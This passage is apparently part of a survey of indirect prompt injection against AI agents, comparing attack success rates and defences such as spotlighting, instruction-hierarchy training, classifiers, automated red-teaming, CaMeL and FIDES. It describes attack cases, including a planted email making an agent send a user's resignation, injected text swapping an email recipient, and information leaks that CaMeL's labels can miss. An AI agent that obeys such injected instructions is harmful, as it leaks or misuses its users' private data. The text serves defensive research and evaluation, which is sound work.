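| Naik and colleagues | 20 prepared texts | One run | The exact data reaches the attacker's address | Zero for one model, above zero for four |

The number of attempts can change an attack success rate more than the choice of model does. Comparing Opus 5's 0.4% rate for one attempt with Fable 5.1's 1.0% for fifteen makes Opus 5 look more resistant to attack. The rate also depends on what a study counts as an attempt. The 8,648 successes in the 2026 competition were 3.2% of all attempts, but 12.8% of the 67,634 entries that participants formally submitted for judging, usually after seeing what the attack did.

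An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against the particular defence being tested. People in a competition adapt their attacks as they go, but replayed attacks stay the same as models improve. A low success rate on a fixed set of attacks may therefore show that a model is robust, or only that it has learned to recognise old attacks. For this reason, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) had people write new attacks for AgentDojo's tasks.

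Some tests measure a model alone, and others measure a finished product with filters around it. Gray Swan's benchmark appears to mix the two. A company that builds its own mail assistant on a provider's model may not get the filters that protect the provider's own app, so it should look for the attack success rate measured without them.

An attack may be counted as successful if it triggers a harmful tool call, completes a theft, or completes a theft that the user cannot notice, and each of these is harder to achieve than the last. *The Attacker Moves Second* uses two definitions. In its competition, an attack succeeded only if the agent finished the user's task as well as the attacker's, while the main results count the attacker's goal alone.

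Model rankings are somewhat safer to compare across tests than attack success rates, but they can change too. Every Claude model in Anthropic's chart did better than every competitor, while in FrontierBreach both Gemini 4 models did better than both Claude models. Both results can be right because the charts include different generations of Gemini. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested 13 models on AgentDojo to see whether such comparisons hold when the attack surface changes, and its title suggests that they often do not.

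These rates are most useful for comparing models, or versions of one model, that faced the same attacks under the same rules. They don't measure the chance that a particular mailbox will leak, which also depends on how many hostile messages arrive, how good they are, and whether the assistant retrieves them. Tests fix all three in advance.

### Are more capable models more robust?

Attacks succeed least often against some of the newest models from the largest companies, which suggests that robustness improves with capability. In FrontierBreach, the later model in a family usually resisted attacks better than the earlier one.

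| Family | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | Grok 4.5, 91.4% | Grok 4.7, 33.3% |
| GPT | GPT-5.6 Sol, 33.3% | GPT-6 Astra, 7.6% |
| Gemini | Gemini 3.6 Flash, 22.4% | Gemini 4 Argon, 4.3% |
| Qwen | Qwen3.7-Max, 36.2% | Qwen3.8-Max, 30.5% |
| GLM | GLM-5.2, 39.0% | GLM-5.3, 37.1% |
| Kimi | Kimi K3, 31.4% | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 50.0% |

The improvements for Grok, GPT and Gemini are far larger than the margins of error, although the models in some of these pairs also differ in size. The changes for Qwen and GLM could be due to chance. Kimi got clearly worse. DeepSeek's V4 Pro (51.4%) was no better than the smaller V4 Flash (49.5%).

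The competitions showed a weaker link between capability and resistance to attack. Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's attack success rate with its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Attacks tended to succeed slightly less often on models with better scores, but with so few models, the correlation of −0.31 could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the science test, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Within the Claude family, the rates did follow the order expected if capability helped: 0.5% for Opus 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for the smallest, Haiku 4.5.

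Zou and colleagues also found in 2025 that GPT-4.5 was not correspondingly harder to attack than GPT-4o, though it was about ten times the size and did better on tests of ability. Giving models more time to reason did not reliably help either. It made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust and did almost nothing for o3-mini. In the later study, replayed attacks succeeded against Kimi K2 30% of the time with reasoning and 35% without it.

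A newer model can also do worse in a particular environment. VentureBeat reported that Opus 4.5, with extended reasoning, resisted all 200 attempts when it operated a computer, while attacks on its successor, Opus 4.6, usually succeeded within 200 attempts in the graphical-interface test mentioned earlier. The two tests may have used different settings, so this is only weak evidence that the model got worse.

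Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability, which fits most of the results. Their conclusion would explain why two models with the same science score can differ so much, and why the Claude models stay close together. It is also compatible with FrontierBreach, because a company's newest model is probably both its most capable and the one it has trained most against injection. A leaderboard cannot separate those two causes. Researchers would have to train models of different ability in the same way against the same attacks, which none of these studies did.

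Making a model more capable can even help an attacker. Naik and colleagues dropped two small models, Claude Haiku 3.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, from their experiment because the models could not handle simple user questions, let alone a theft involving three agents. A company that replaced such a model with a better one would get an assistant that can finish longer tasks, including an attacker's.

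## Experiments on training, prompting and filtering as defences

Developers have tried to lower these success rates in four main ways. They mark untrusted text so that the model can recognise it, train models to rank instructions by source, screen text with a separate classifier, and use automated attacks to find weaknesses and then retrain the model. All four depend on a model judging text correctly, unlike designs that limit what an agent can do regardless of what it has read. Developers mostly reported excellent results for their own defences, but many of the defences did much worse once other researchers adapted their attacks to them.

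### Marking untrusted text

*Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft, 2024) introduced three ways to mark untrusted documents. The simplest puts a symbol before and after the document. Datamarking puts a symbol between all the words, and encoding converts the whole document into a code such as base64, which capable models can read. With all three, the prompt describes the marking and tells the model not to follow instructions in the marked text.

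Researchers tested spotlighting on 1,000 documents containing an instruction to reply with a single keyword. In summarisation tasks, datamarking cut the attack success rate from about 50% to 3.1% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 40% to zero on an older model. Encoding cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate to zero for summarisation and 1.8% for question answering. Datamarking did not reduce performance on four standard language benchmarks. Encoding made GPT-3.5 Turbo perform much worse on them because the model made decoding mistakes, but GPT-4 performed well.

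These attacks were all variations on one simple request, and none was designed to get past spotlighting. The benefit also varied by model. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) report that on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, spotlighting cut the success rate of one automated attack from 97.6% to 3%, but 67.8% of the model's replies were empty. On Gemini 2.0, spotlighting helped only slightly.

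Models that already resist attacks well may gain little from extra prompting. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, tested a related method that repeats the trusted instructions after the untrusted text. It made GPT-5 Mini more robust but slightly less capable. After the researchers trained the model to resist attacks, add-on defences of this sort added little robustness and reduced capability more than before, and some made the model easier to attack.

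### Training models to rank their sources

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), a paper from OpenAI, compares language models to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. It proposes training the model to defer to the more trusted source when instructions conflict. OpenAI currently ranks its own instructions first, then the application developer's, then the user's, and anything a tool returns last.

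Guo and colleagues give the rule an exact form. Take the sources from most to least trusted, and let Cᵢ be the set of replies that would satisfy source i. The replies still acceptable after source i are

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one reply is in both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise

where B₀ is the set of all possible replies. The model therefore obeys a less trusted source only as far as the more trusted ones allow.

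Taken literally, this rule would not stop a typical theft from a mailbox. If the owner asks for a summary and a stranger's email asks the assistant to forward a password-reset message, the instructions don't conflict, because the assistant can do both. The rule blocks the theft only if a more trusted source has told the model to take no instructions from emails, or if training has taught it to act as though one had. The hierarchy also depends on correct labels. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that training makes the model more likely to obey any text that the surrounding software labels as privileged.

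Two academic methods aim to separate the request from the data. *StruQ* (2024) uses software to put them in separate fields and trains the model to answer only the request. *StruQ* claimed security against a wide range of human-written injections, with minimal loss of usefulness. *SecAlign* (2024) trains the model to prefer answering the real request over the injected one. Computer-optimised attacks succeeded 89% and 97% of the time against two undefended models, and less than a quarter as often against SecAlign as against StruQ.

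*A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) retested both methods and found that they made models somewhat less useful, contrary to the original claims. Attacks against StruQ succeeded 7% to 100% of the time, depending on the attack and the benchmark.

*Meta-SecAlign* (2025) adapted the approach to agents, and the trained model takes no more computation to run than before. In *DefenseComposer* (2026), no attack succeeded against a small version of Meta-SecAlign, but it completed only 2 of 40 ordinary tasks. The same model without the defence completed no more tasks, and no attack succeeded against it either.

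In the more recent IH-Challenge training, an attacker model writes an instruction that conflicts with a more trusted one and revises it based on GPT-5 Mini's response. GPT-5 Mini then trains on the result. The tasks are simple, such as keeping a PIN secret, so an ordinary program can check whether the model followed the more trusted instruction. Some tasks penalise needless refusals.

Guo and colleagues then paid 127 people to attack the model and revise their attempts as they went. The attackers succeeded in 36.2% of their assignments against the original GPT-5 Mini and 11.7% against the trained version. When a second copy of the model also checked the replies, they succeeded in 7.1%. The success rate per attempt fell from 1.5% to 0.4% with training, and to 0.2% with this check added.

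The training modestly lowered some measures of answer quality. GPT-5 Mini's win rate against OpenAI's older o1 model fell from 71% to 66%, and a score for how well its style suited users fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Its results in science and mathematics held steady. The gain in robustness was also limited. When the researchers trained an attacker against the finished model, the attacker's success rate kept climbing, though more slowly with the checker in place. The human attackers mostly tried to break rules like the one about the PIN, so the 11.7% figure is not an estimate of how often a mailbox would leak.

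### Screening text with classifiers

A classifier reads what a tool returns, or what the model is about to send, and labels it hostile or harmless. Developers like classifiers because they can add one without changing the main model. But a classifier can miss an attack or block legitimate work.

In Google's early tests on Gemini 1.5, Shi and colleagues asked the model to check its own work. It caught between 91% and 100% of the attacks that would have succeeded and raised false alarms on no more than 2% of harmless cases. A separate classifier that examined the retrieved text raised false alarms on 31.1% of harmless cases with Gemini 1.5 Pro and 82.1% with Flash. The harmless cases were summaries of spam emails, which may have been unusually likely to trigger the classifier.

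Later tests of detectors that anyone can download found a similar trade-off. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports that ProtectAI's detector caught only 8% of indirect injections and flagged 4.2% of harmless inputs. Deepset's caught 99.8% of attacks but also flagged 82.4% of harmless inputs. A general language model used as the judge caught between 11% and 93% of indirect injections, depending on how the researchers worded its instructions.

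A detector that rarely flags harmless email may still raise many false alarms inside an agent. In *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), ProtectAI's detector flagged 1.2% of harmless emails but 30.1% of harmless tool results on AgentDojo. It would have stopped 69.1% of tasks. That share is higher because an agent usually reads several results per task, and one alarm stops the task. If an agent reads three harmless results and the alarms are independent, the chance of at least one alarm is 1 − 0.699³, or about 66%. Other detectors in the study raised almost no false alarms.

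Studies that report only attack success can overlook this drawback. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) adds that they mix up the detector's performance with the model's, since a model may ignore an attack that the detector missed.

Filtering the output can work very well if the operator knows exactly what to look for. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups with an attacker that learned from its failures. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary application code, which checked replies before the user saw them, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. However, the researchers had planted the secrets themselves, so they knew what the filter had to look for. Nobody has a list of the sentences that must not leave a real mailbox, and a sentence that is fine to send to a colleague may be harmful to send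 to a stranger.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

*The Attacker Moves Second*, by Milad Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions, is the broadest test of these defences. The researchers attacked 12 published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaking, using whichever method they thought most likely to work against each. Some methods were automated and adjusted after each failed attempt. The researchers also ran a contest in which more than 500 people competed for cash prizes. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

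The researchers tested the defences aimed at agents on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, allowing an automated search up to 800 tries at each. The table gives the results for two of the models. It has no fixed-attack column for GPT-5 Mini because those attacks never succeeded against that model, with or without a defence.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, user tasks completed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attacks | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive attacks | GPT-5 Mini, user tasks completed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive attacks |
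|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 72% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 76% | 47% |
| Repeating the user's request | 73% | 21% | 95% | 75% | 69% |
| Protect AI (classifier) | 39% | 15% | 90% | 42% | 81% |
| PIGuard (classifier) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 54% | 49% |
| Prompt Guard (classifier) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 77% | 75% |
| Google's Model Armor (classifier) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 61% | 56% |
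| MELON (compares two runs of the agent) | 58% | 0% | 89% | 66% | 71% |

GPT-5 Mini shows most clearly how a fixed test can mislead. It looked perfectly secure against AgentDojo's standard attack, but the adaptive search succeeded against it in 75% of scenarios. The same problem affected Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection. Its reported attack success rate on AgentDojo's fixed attacks was 2%, but the adaptive search reached 96%. PIGuard was the most effective defence on Gemini, but with it Gemini completed only about half as many of the user's tasks.

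Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defences added no robustness. Spotlighting may be an exception, since in their own results it lowered the attack success rate against GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. That is a large drop over 80 scenarios, although the search's results varied considerably between runs.

The human attackers did better than the search. At least one participant succeeded in every one of 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a similar gap between fixed and adaptive attacks on small models. On Qwen3-4B, the highest success rate, averaged over the defences, rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones.

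Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers generous conditions. For example, the automated search received the classifiers' confidence scores, which a stranger sending an email would not normally see. The researchers wanted to test whether the defences were reliable, and state that they were not studying how hard each one was to break. The study is therefore strong evidence against claims of near-perfect protection, but weaker evidence about what an ordinary criminal could do.

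### Automated attack and retraining

Since fixed collections of attacks go out of date, providers have begun to generate new attacks continually and train their models on them. Shi and colleagues describe how Google did this for Gemini. Google's automated attackers searched for a single text that would make the model send out private data, such as a passport number, in conversations the attackers had never seen. Producing a highly successful text against an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10. Google then trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks paired with the correct responses.

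The report says attack success fell by about 47% on average, but its table shows a fall of 47 percentage points, from 89% to 42%, averaged over three attack methods and two scenarios. A real attacker would choose the best method, and the gains against that were smaller. Its success rate fell from 99.8% to 53.6% when the data left by email, but only from 100% to 94.6% when the data left through a calendar event, using a tool that Google had kept out of the training. On 1,799 older attacks, the rate had fallen from 92% to 18%, and Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had tested only those.

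Adding a written warning after the untrusted text lowered the calendar figure from 94.6% to 6.2%. With the same warning, the figure for the untrained Gemini 2.0 was 10.8%, so most of the protection in that scenario came from the warning. But the warning told the model not to reveal private information, which would also get in the way when a user wants to share some. Shi and colleagues suspect that it would work less well against attacks with several steps. The training caused no noticeable loss in general ability.

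OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) described a similar cycle for Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent. OpenAI trained a model to attack the agent, let this attacker test each attempt in a simulator, and showed it the agent's reasoning, which outsiders cannot see. In one demonstration, a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI retrained the agent on the new attacks and sent the update to all Atlas users, but published no success rates from before or after the retraining.

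OpenAI wrote in the same post that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to online scams. Outside experts agreed that the risk comes with the technology and called it "a feature not a bug", according to the headline of Nolan (2025), *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*.

Seven months later, OpenAI published figures in *GPT‑Red* (2026), which describes an attacker model trained alongside a group of defending models. GPT-Red earned rewards for successful injections, and the defenders earned them for resisting and still finishing the user's task. In OpenAI's copy of the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 Sol on GPT-Red's attacks, after which the model failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's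 direct injections. OpenAI found no loss of ordinary capability, and says the gains did not come from refusing legitimate requests.

The 0.05% figure is for direct injections by the same attacker that supplied the training material. The Decoder notes that about 3.8% of a stronger set of injections still succeeded. GPT-5.6 Sol did far worse against the different attacks in FrontierBreach, where the attack success rate was 33.3%. OpenAI describes the model's successor, GPT-6 Astra, as significantly more robust, and Astra's much lower attack success rate on FrontierBreach supports that.

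Attackers are improving too. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) used 16 cooperating agents, which shared up to 320 tries, to attack each of 100 scenarios. The goal was always a harmless tool call unrelated to the user's request, so a model could not resist an attack just by recognising something dangerous. Google DeepMind, where the researchers work, had switched off the protections that normally surround its Gemini models.

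With Gemini 4 Argon as both attacker and defender, the defender resisted attack for 150 tries in 87% of scenarios and for the full budget in 66%. The corresponding figures for Gemini 3.8 Flash were 34% and 10%. Three leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, resisted for the full budget in 1% of scenarios.

The result depended heavily on which model was attacking. Older Gemini models almost never broke Gemini 4 Argon within 150 tries, and open-weight models did so in at most 3.3% of scenarios. A provider that tests its new model only against older attacking models could wrongly conclude that it had solved the problem. It would have to repeat the tests and the training whenever attackers gained access to a stronger model.

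### What a lower success rate is worth

Providers reply that a defence can be worth having even if it doesn't guarantee protection. OpenAI says it aims to keep making Atlas harder to exploit. Shi and colleagues argue that combining training with protections outside the model pushes attackers towards methods that are more expensive or easier to detect. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, since they consider classifiers useful against unsophisticated attackers.

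The argument is sound for attackers who want to make money from many victims. Suppose an attacker spends C on developing a hostile email and c on sending each copy, and that each copy succeeds with probability p and earns v when it does. Sending N copies is profitable if

N (pv − c) > C

If an attack costs $1,000 to develop and nothing to send, and each success earns $50, an attacker with a 1% success rate breaks even after 2,000 emails. At a 0.05% success rate, breaking even takes 40,000 emails. If each email also costs three cents to send, the attack at 0.05% loses money however many the attacker sends. A low enough success rate can therefore make an attack unprofitable even though it sometimes works. This argument is much weaker for a single valuable target, such as a chief executive's mailbox, because the attacker may be willing to spend thousands of dollars to get in once.

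Evidence is mixed on whether defences make attacks expensive enough to deter attackers. Among the scenarios where the search in *The Attacker Moves Second* eventually succeeded, the median number of tries against Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 13 without a defence to 46 with PIGuard. If an attack costs $10 to develop, making it three or four times as expensive will deter few people. In one scenario of the human contest, MELON was a much bigger obstacle, cutting the share of successful submissions against Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning from 11.1% to 0.4%. But it did not protect GPT-5 on a low reasoning setting, where the share rose from 1.9% to 2.4%.

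A fair test of the providers' reply would measure how attack success grows with the attacker's money, working time and number of attempts, with and without the defence. The attacker should know how the defence works and have the best model that criminals can get, but receive only the feedback that a stranger would. Testers should then try the finished text on mailboxes and requests that the attacker has not seen, because reusing one text on many victims reduces the money and work needed per victim. They should also record how many attempts the provider would have noticed.

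The same test also has to measure the defence's drawbacks for its users. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a protocol that is meant for a different type of defence but would work here too. The protocol records how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes, how often it asks the user for approval, and how much extra computing the defence needs.

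No published study covers all of this. Google's 2025 report tested its attacks on unseen conversations and estimated what they cost to develop, but the models it tested are now old. Kurakin and colleagues varied both the attacker's strength and its number of tries on current models. However, they developed a separate attack for each scenario and did not measure how much the protections they had switched off would have helped.

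## System designs that limit what an injected instruction can do

Some designs assume that a model will sometimes follow a hostile instruction, however it was trained. They use ordinary software to decide which tool calls may run and where data may go, and the text of an email cannot change that software's rules. How well this protects a mailbox depends on what the rules cover and how much freedom the assistant needs to do the user's task.

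### Separating planning from reading

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing an assistant's work between two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but it never receives untrusted content. The quarantined model processes untrusted content and has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes material between them.

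If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model tells the controller to fetch it. The controller stores the text under a name, such as VAR1, and gives the privileged model only the name. The privileged model then requests a summary of VAR1. The controller sends the email's text to the quarantined model, stores the summary as VAR2 and displays it at the privileged model's request. If the email contains a request for the owner's password-reset messages, the quarantined model may try to comply, but it can't search or send mail. The privileged model can do both, but it never receives the email's text.

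The summary is untrusted too, because a hostile email can make the quarantined model write new instructions into it. Willison therefore let the privileged model see the quarantined model's output only when ordinary software could check it against a fixed list, such as a list of email categories.

He called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and more awkward to use. A single programming mistake that passes untrusted text to the privileged model removes the protection, and a false summary could still persuade the user to copy private text onto a hostile website.

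### CaMeL: turning the request into a program

The two-model design has another weakness, which Willison had not noticed. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed it out in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) and introduced a system called CaMeL to fix it. Willison explains their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025).

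A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and adds that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model can plan this without reading the notes, but the quarantined model has to read them to find the address. If an attacker has put text in the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The privileged model then sends the document there, following its plan exactly except that the attacker has changed one value in it.

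CaMeL deals with the request in four steps:

1. The privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a program in a restricted version of Python. The program finds the notes, has the quarantined model extract the document's name and Bob's address, fetches the document and sends it.
2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, attaches labels to each value. They record where the value came from and who may read it.
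3. The quarantined model extracts an address from the notes. The interpreter labels the address as untrusted because it came from an untrusted source.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy. The policy for sending email might require a trusted recipient. The attacker's address came from the notes and is not one the user already trusts, so the interpreter does not send the document without the user's approval.

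The hostile address therefore stops at the fourth step. Bob's real address would stop there too if he were a new contact, because the interpreter can't distinguish a legitimate unknown address from a hostile one.

An attacker could instead change the document's name and leave Bob's address alone. A check on recipients would not catch this, but the labels also record who may read each document, so the interpreter can refuse to send Bob a file he has no right to see. If Bob is allowed to read both files, he could still receive the wrong one.

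CaMeL stands for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning". Its labels serve a similar purpose to the capabilities Hardy wanted for Tymshare's compiler. The labels let the system check authority over a particular piece of data instead of relying on the assistant's general right to send email.

The division can also help with privacy. Reading an email is easier than planning a task, so a small quarantined model could run on the user's own computer. The provider of the privileged model would then receive the user's request but not the contents of the mailbox.

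### FIDES: labels in an ordinary agent loop

CaMeL's privileged model writes its program before any model reads the data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that keeps the usual loop, in which the model chooses a tool call, receives the result and chooses again. FIDES attaches a confidentiality label and an integrity label to everything in that loop. The confidentiality label lists who may read the data. The integrity label records whether the data is trusted or, in a more detailed version, who could have written it.

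When an agent combines two pieces of data, x and y, the labels combine as well:

readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

writers(x and y) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one email and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. If these are instead lists of people who could have written each email, any of the four could have influenced the summary.

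FIDES then applies policies to tool calls. One policy allows a call with consequences, such as a bank transfer, only if no untrusted data influenced it. Another allows data to leave through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel is allowed to read the data. The second policy alone would limit where the agent could send data, but a hostile email could still steer the agent.

The first policy would stop an ordinary agent from doing most useful work, because everything the agent does after reading a stranger's email counts as untrusted. FIDES therefore hides untrusted results in variables, as Willison proposed, but leaves trusted results visible. A developer can also write a finer policy, for example one that requires a trusted recipient but allows an untrusted message body.

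Some tasks need the agent to learn something from hidden text. For example, a user may ask the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. FIDES can ask a quarantined model whether there is a request and restrict the answer to yes or no. An answer chosen from n options carries at most log₂ n bits of information, so a yes or no carries at most one bit, which is too little to contain an instruction. The policy may let the agent act on that answer. Asking many questions loosens the limit, since ten yes-or-no answers can carry ten bits. A stranger can still put a false meeting in the calendar if the policy accepts event details from an email.

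Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated accounts. The percentages in the table are the share of ordinary tasks completed without an attack. The attack counts leave out cases that the researchers inspected and judged not to be real successes.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Bank | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
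| Ordinary agent, with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES, with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The policies stopped the attacks even without FIDES's hidden variables. The variables recovered some of the lost work in every setting except travel, where GPT-4o often misused them. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from the same period, raised FIDES's result there to 68%.

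FIDES comes with a mathematical guarantee called explicit secrecy. Imagine two versions of a user's accounts, d₁ and d₂, which contain the same public data but different secrets. Let g be the combined effect of the actions the agent takes in the first version. Explicit secrecy means that

if d₁ and d₂ agree on all public data, then g(d₁) and g(d₂) also agree on all public data.

The agent's actions therefore cannot copy a secret into a place that outsiders can read. But the guarantee compares the same actions in both versions, so it doesn't cover what someone can learn from which actions the agent chooses. If an agent emails a colleague only when a medical test is positive, the email's arrival reveals the result, regardless of its contents. Costa and colleagues accepted this limit because a stricter rule would forbid almost any public action after the agent had read a secret. The guarantee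 also doesn't cover what an observer could learn from the timing or size of network traffic.

### Narrower assistants

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current kinds of language model. They recommend building agents for narrower jobs and ensuring that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input cannot trigger any harmful action. The fourth of their six patterns is Willison's, and the fifth is CaMeL's.

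| Pattern | How it works | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Trigger an action on the list, if the injection is in the request |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading untrusted content | Change what goes into a call, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, which another step combines with the rest | Get its own document misclassified |
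| Dual LLM | One model plans and another reads | Tamper with text that the quarantined model writes |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program before the data arrives | Change the data the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the first step, such as a database query |

Suppose a user asks an agent to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. An ordinary agent that reads all the files together might follow an instruction in one of them and send other files to an attacker. In the map-reduce pattern, a separate model reads each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can still get a malicious file sent to the accounts department, but could have done the same with a fake invoice.

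Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think a fixed plan would seldom interfere with a mail and calendar assistant's work, because strangers' messages should rarely decide which actions it takes. But a fixed plan alone is not enough to protect the mailbox. If the user asks for a reply to an attacker's email, using information from recent mail, the plan already includes searching the mailbox and writing to the attacker. The injection only has to change what the assistant searches for and puts in the reply. The researchers note that it could hide the data in characters that don't show on the screen, so even a careful user might approve the message. Labels on the data could stop this by showing that the attacker has no right to read it.

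Meta's Rule of Two, introduced earlier, allows an agent as a whole only two of three ingredients: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the power to change things or communicate externally. A developer can check this without writing labels or an interpreter. But an assistant connected to an ordinary mailbox already has the first two, because the mailbox is private and full of untrusted content. Under the rule, it could summarise mail but not reply to it. CaMeL and FIDES are attempts to let one assistant do both by controlling how the ingredients are combined within a task.

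### Isolation without a fixed plan

*AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, February 2026) describes a system that tries to keep hostile text out of an agent's main context while letting the agent change its plan as it works. Wen, Xiao and colleagues observed that an injection in an ordinary agent stays in the context and can influence every later decision. When an undefended agent made four tool calls, an injection in the first result succeeded 60.5% of the time, compared with 5.9% for one that first appeared in the third result.

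In AgentSys, the main agent starts a separate worker agent for each tool call. The worker reads the full result and returns only certain fields, and ordinary software checks their format. Workers can start other workers for further steps. On AgentDojo, isolation alone reduced the attack success rate to 2.19%. Adding a component that checks further tool calls and another that cleans up text lowered it to 0.78%. AgentSys completed 64.4% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than the undefended agent's 63.5%, perhaps because the main agent had less irrelevant text to process.

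That result is much better for users than FIDES's, but AgentSys does not offer the same kind of guarantee. A format check can confirm that a field contains an email address, but not that the address is Bob's. Any protection against that attack has to come from the other checks.

A defence published in November 2026 works at a lower level, in the kernel, which is the core of an operating system. Programs go through the kernel whenever they open a file, start another program or connect to a network. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes Argus, a system that records what the user asked for and compares it with what the agent's processes do. If an action doesn't fit the request, Argus stops only the process responsible and tells the agent why, so the agent can try another way to finish the task.

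Unlike CaMeL, Argus requires no change to the agent's software. Its developers tested it in 126 attack runs and 43 harmless runs, using two Claude models (Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6), GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.1. Its defence success rate averaged 74.1%, ranging from 61.1% to 100% depending on the model, and the agents kept at least 96.8% of their usefulness. Argus uses fixed checks for common behaviour. When those can't settle whether an action fits the request, it interprets the request's meaning, and it can make mistakes in doing so, as a classifier can.

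Argus suits agents that run commands on a computer better than assistants that reach a mailbox through a connector. An email to the user's manager and an email to a thief can both look to the kernel like a connection to Google, because the recipient's address is inside the request. CaMeL's interpreter would check that address.

### What the proofs leave out

CaMeL had no proof comparable to FIDES's when it appeared, and its designers called for one. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) shows why this matters by identifying a leak that CaMeL's labels can miss. The leak can occur when a program changes a variable only if a condition that depends on secret data is true. CaMeL marks the variable as secret if the program makes the change but leaves it labelled public if the program skips the change, even though the unchanged value also reveals whether the condition was true.

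They found a second leak outside the interpreter. When a policy blocks a program, the block itself can reveal one bit about the secret data. CaMeL runs the interpreter inside an ordinary retry loop that doesn't track labels, so repeated attempts could reveal more. Both leaks require a suitable program, and a privileged model that has read only an honest request is unlikely to write one. Still, because of these leaks, CaMeL's labels can't be treated as proved correct.

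Garby and colleagues designed a programming language for agents in which every value carries a label. They proved that secret data cannot change the probability of anything an outsider sees, though the outsider may still learn something from whether the program finishes. They verified the proof with the proof checker Lean. This guarantee is stronger than explicit secrecy because it covers what the agent's choices reveal. It also applies to programs that a model writes while the agent is running.

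The proof assumes that developers label data sources correctly and put checks on the tools that need them. The language also lets a program declare untrusted data trusted, because some ordinary tasks would otherwise be impossible. In 1,296 attack runs in AgentDojo's banking environment, the researchers' agent failed twice. Both times, the user had asked it to read a file and make the payment described there, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent did what the user asked, so it could have prevented the loss only by judging whether the file was true. CaMeL's designers encountered the same case and considered it outside what their system was meant to prevent.

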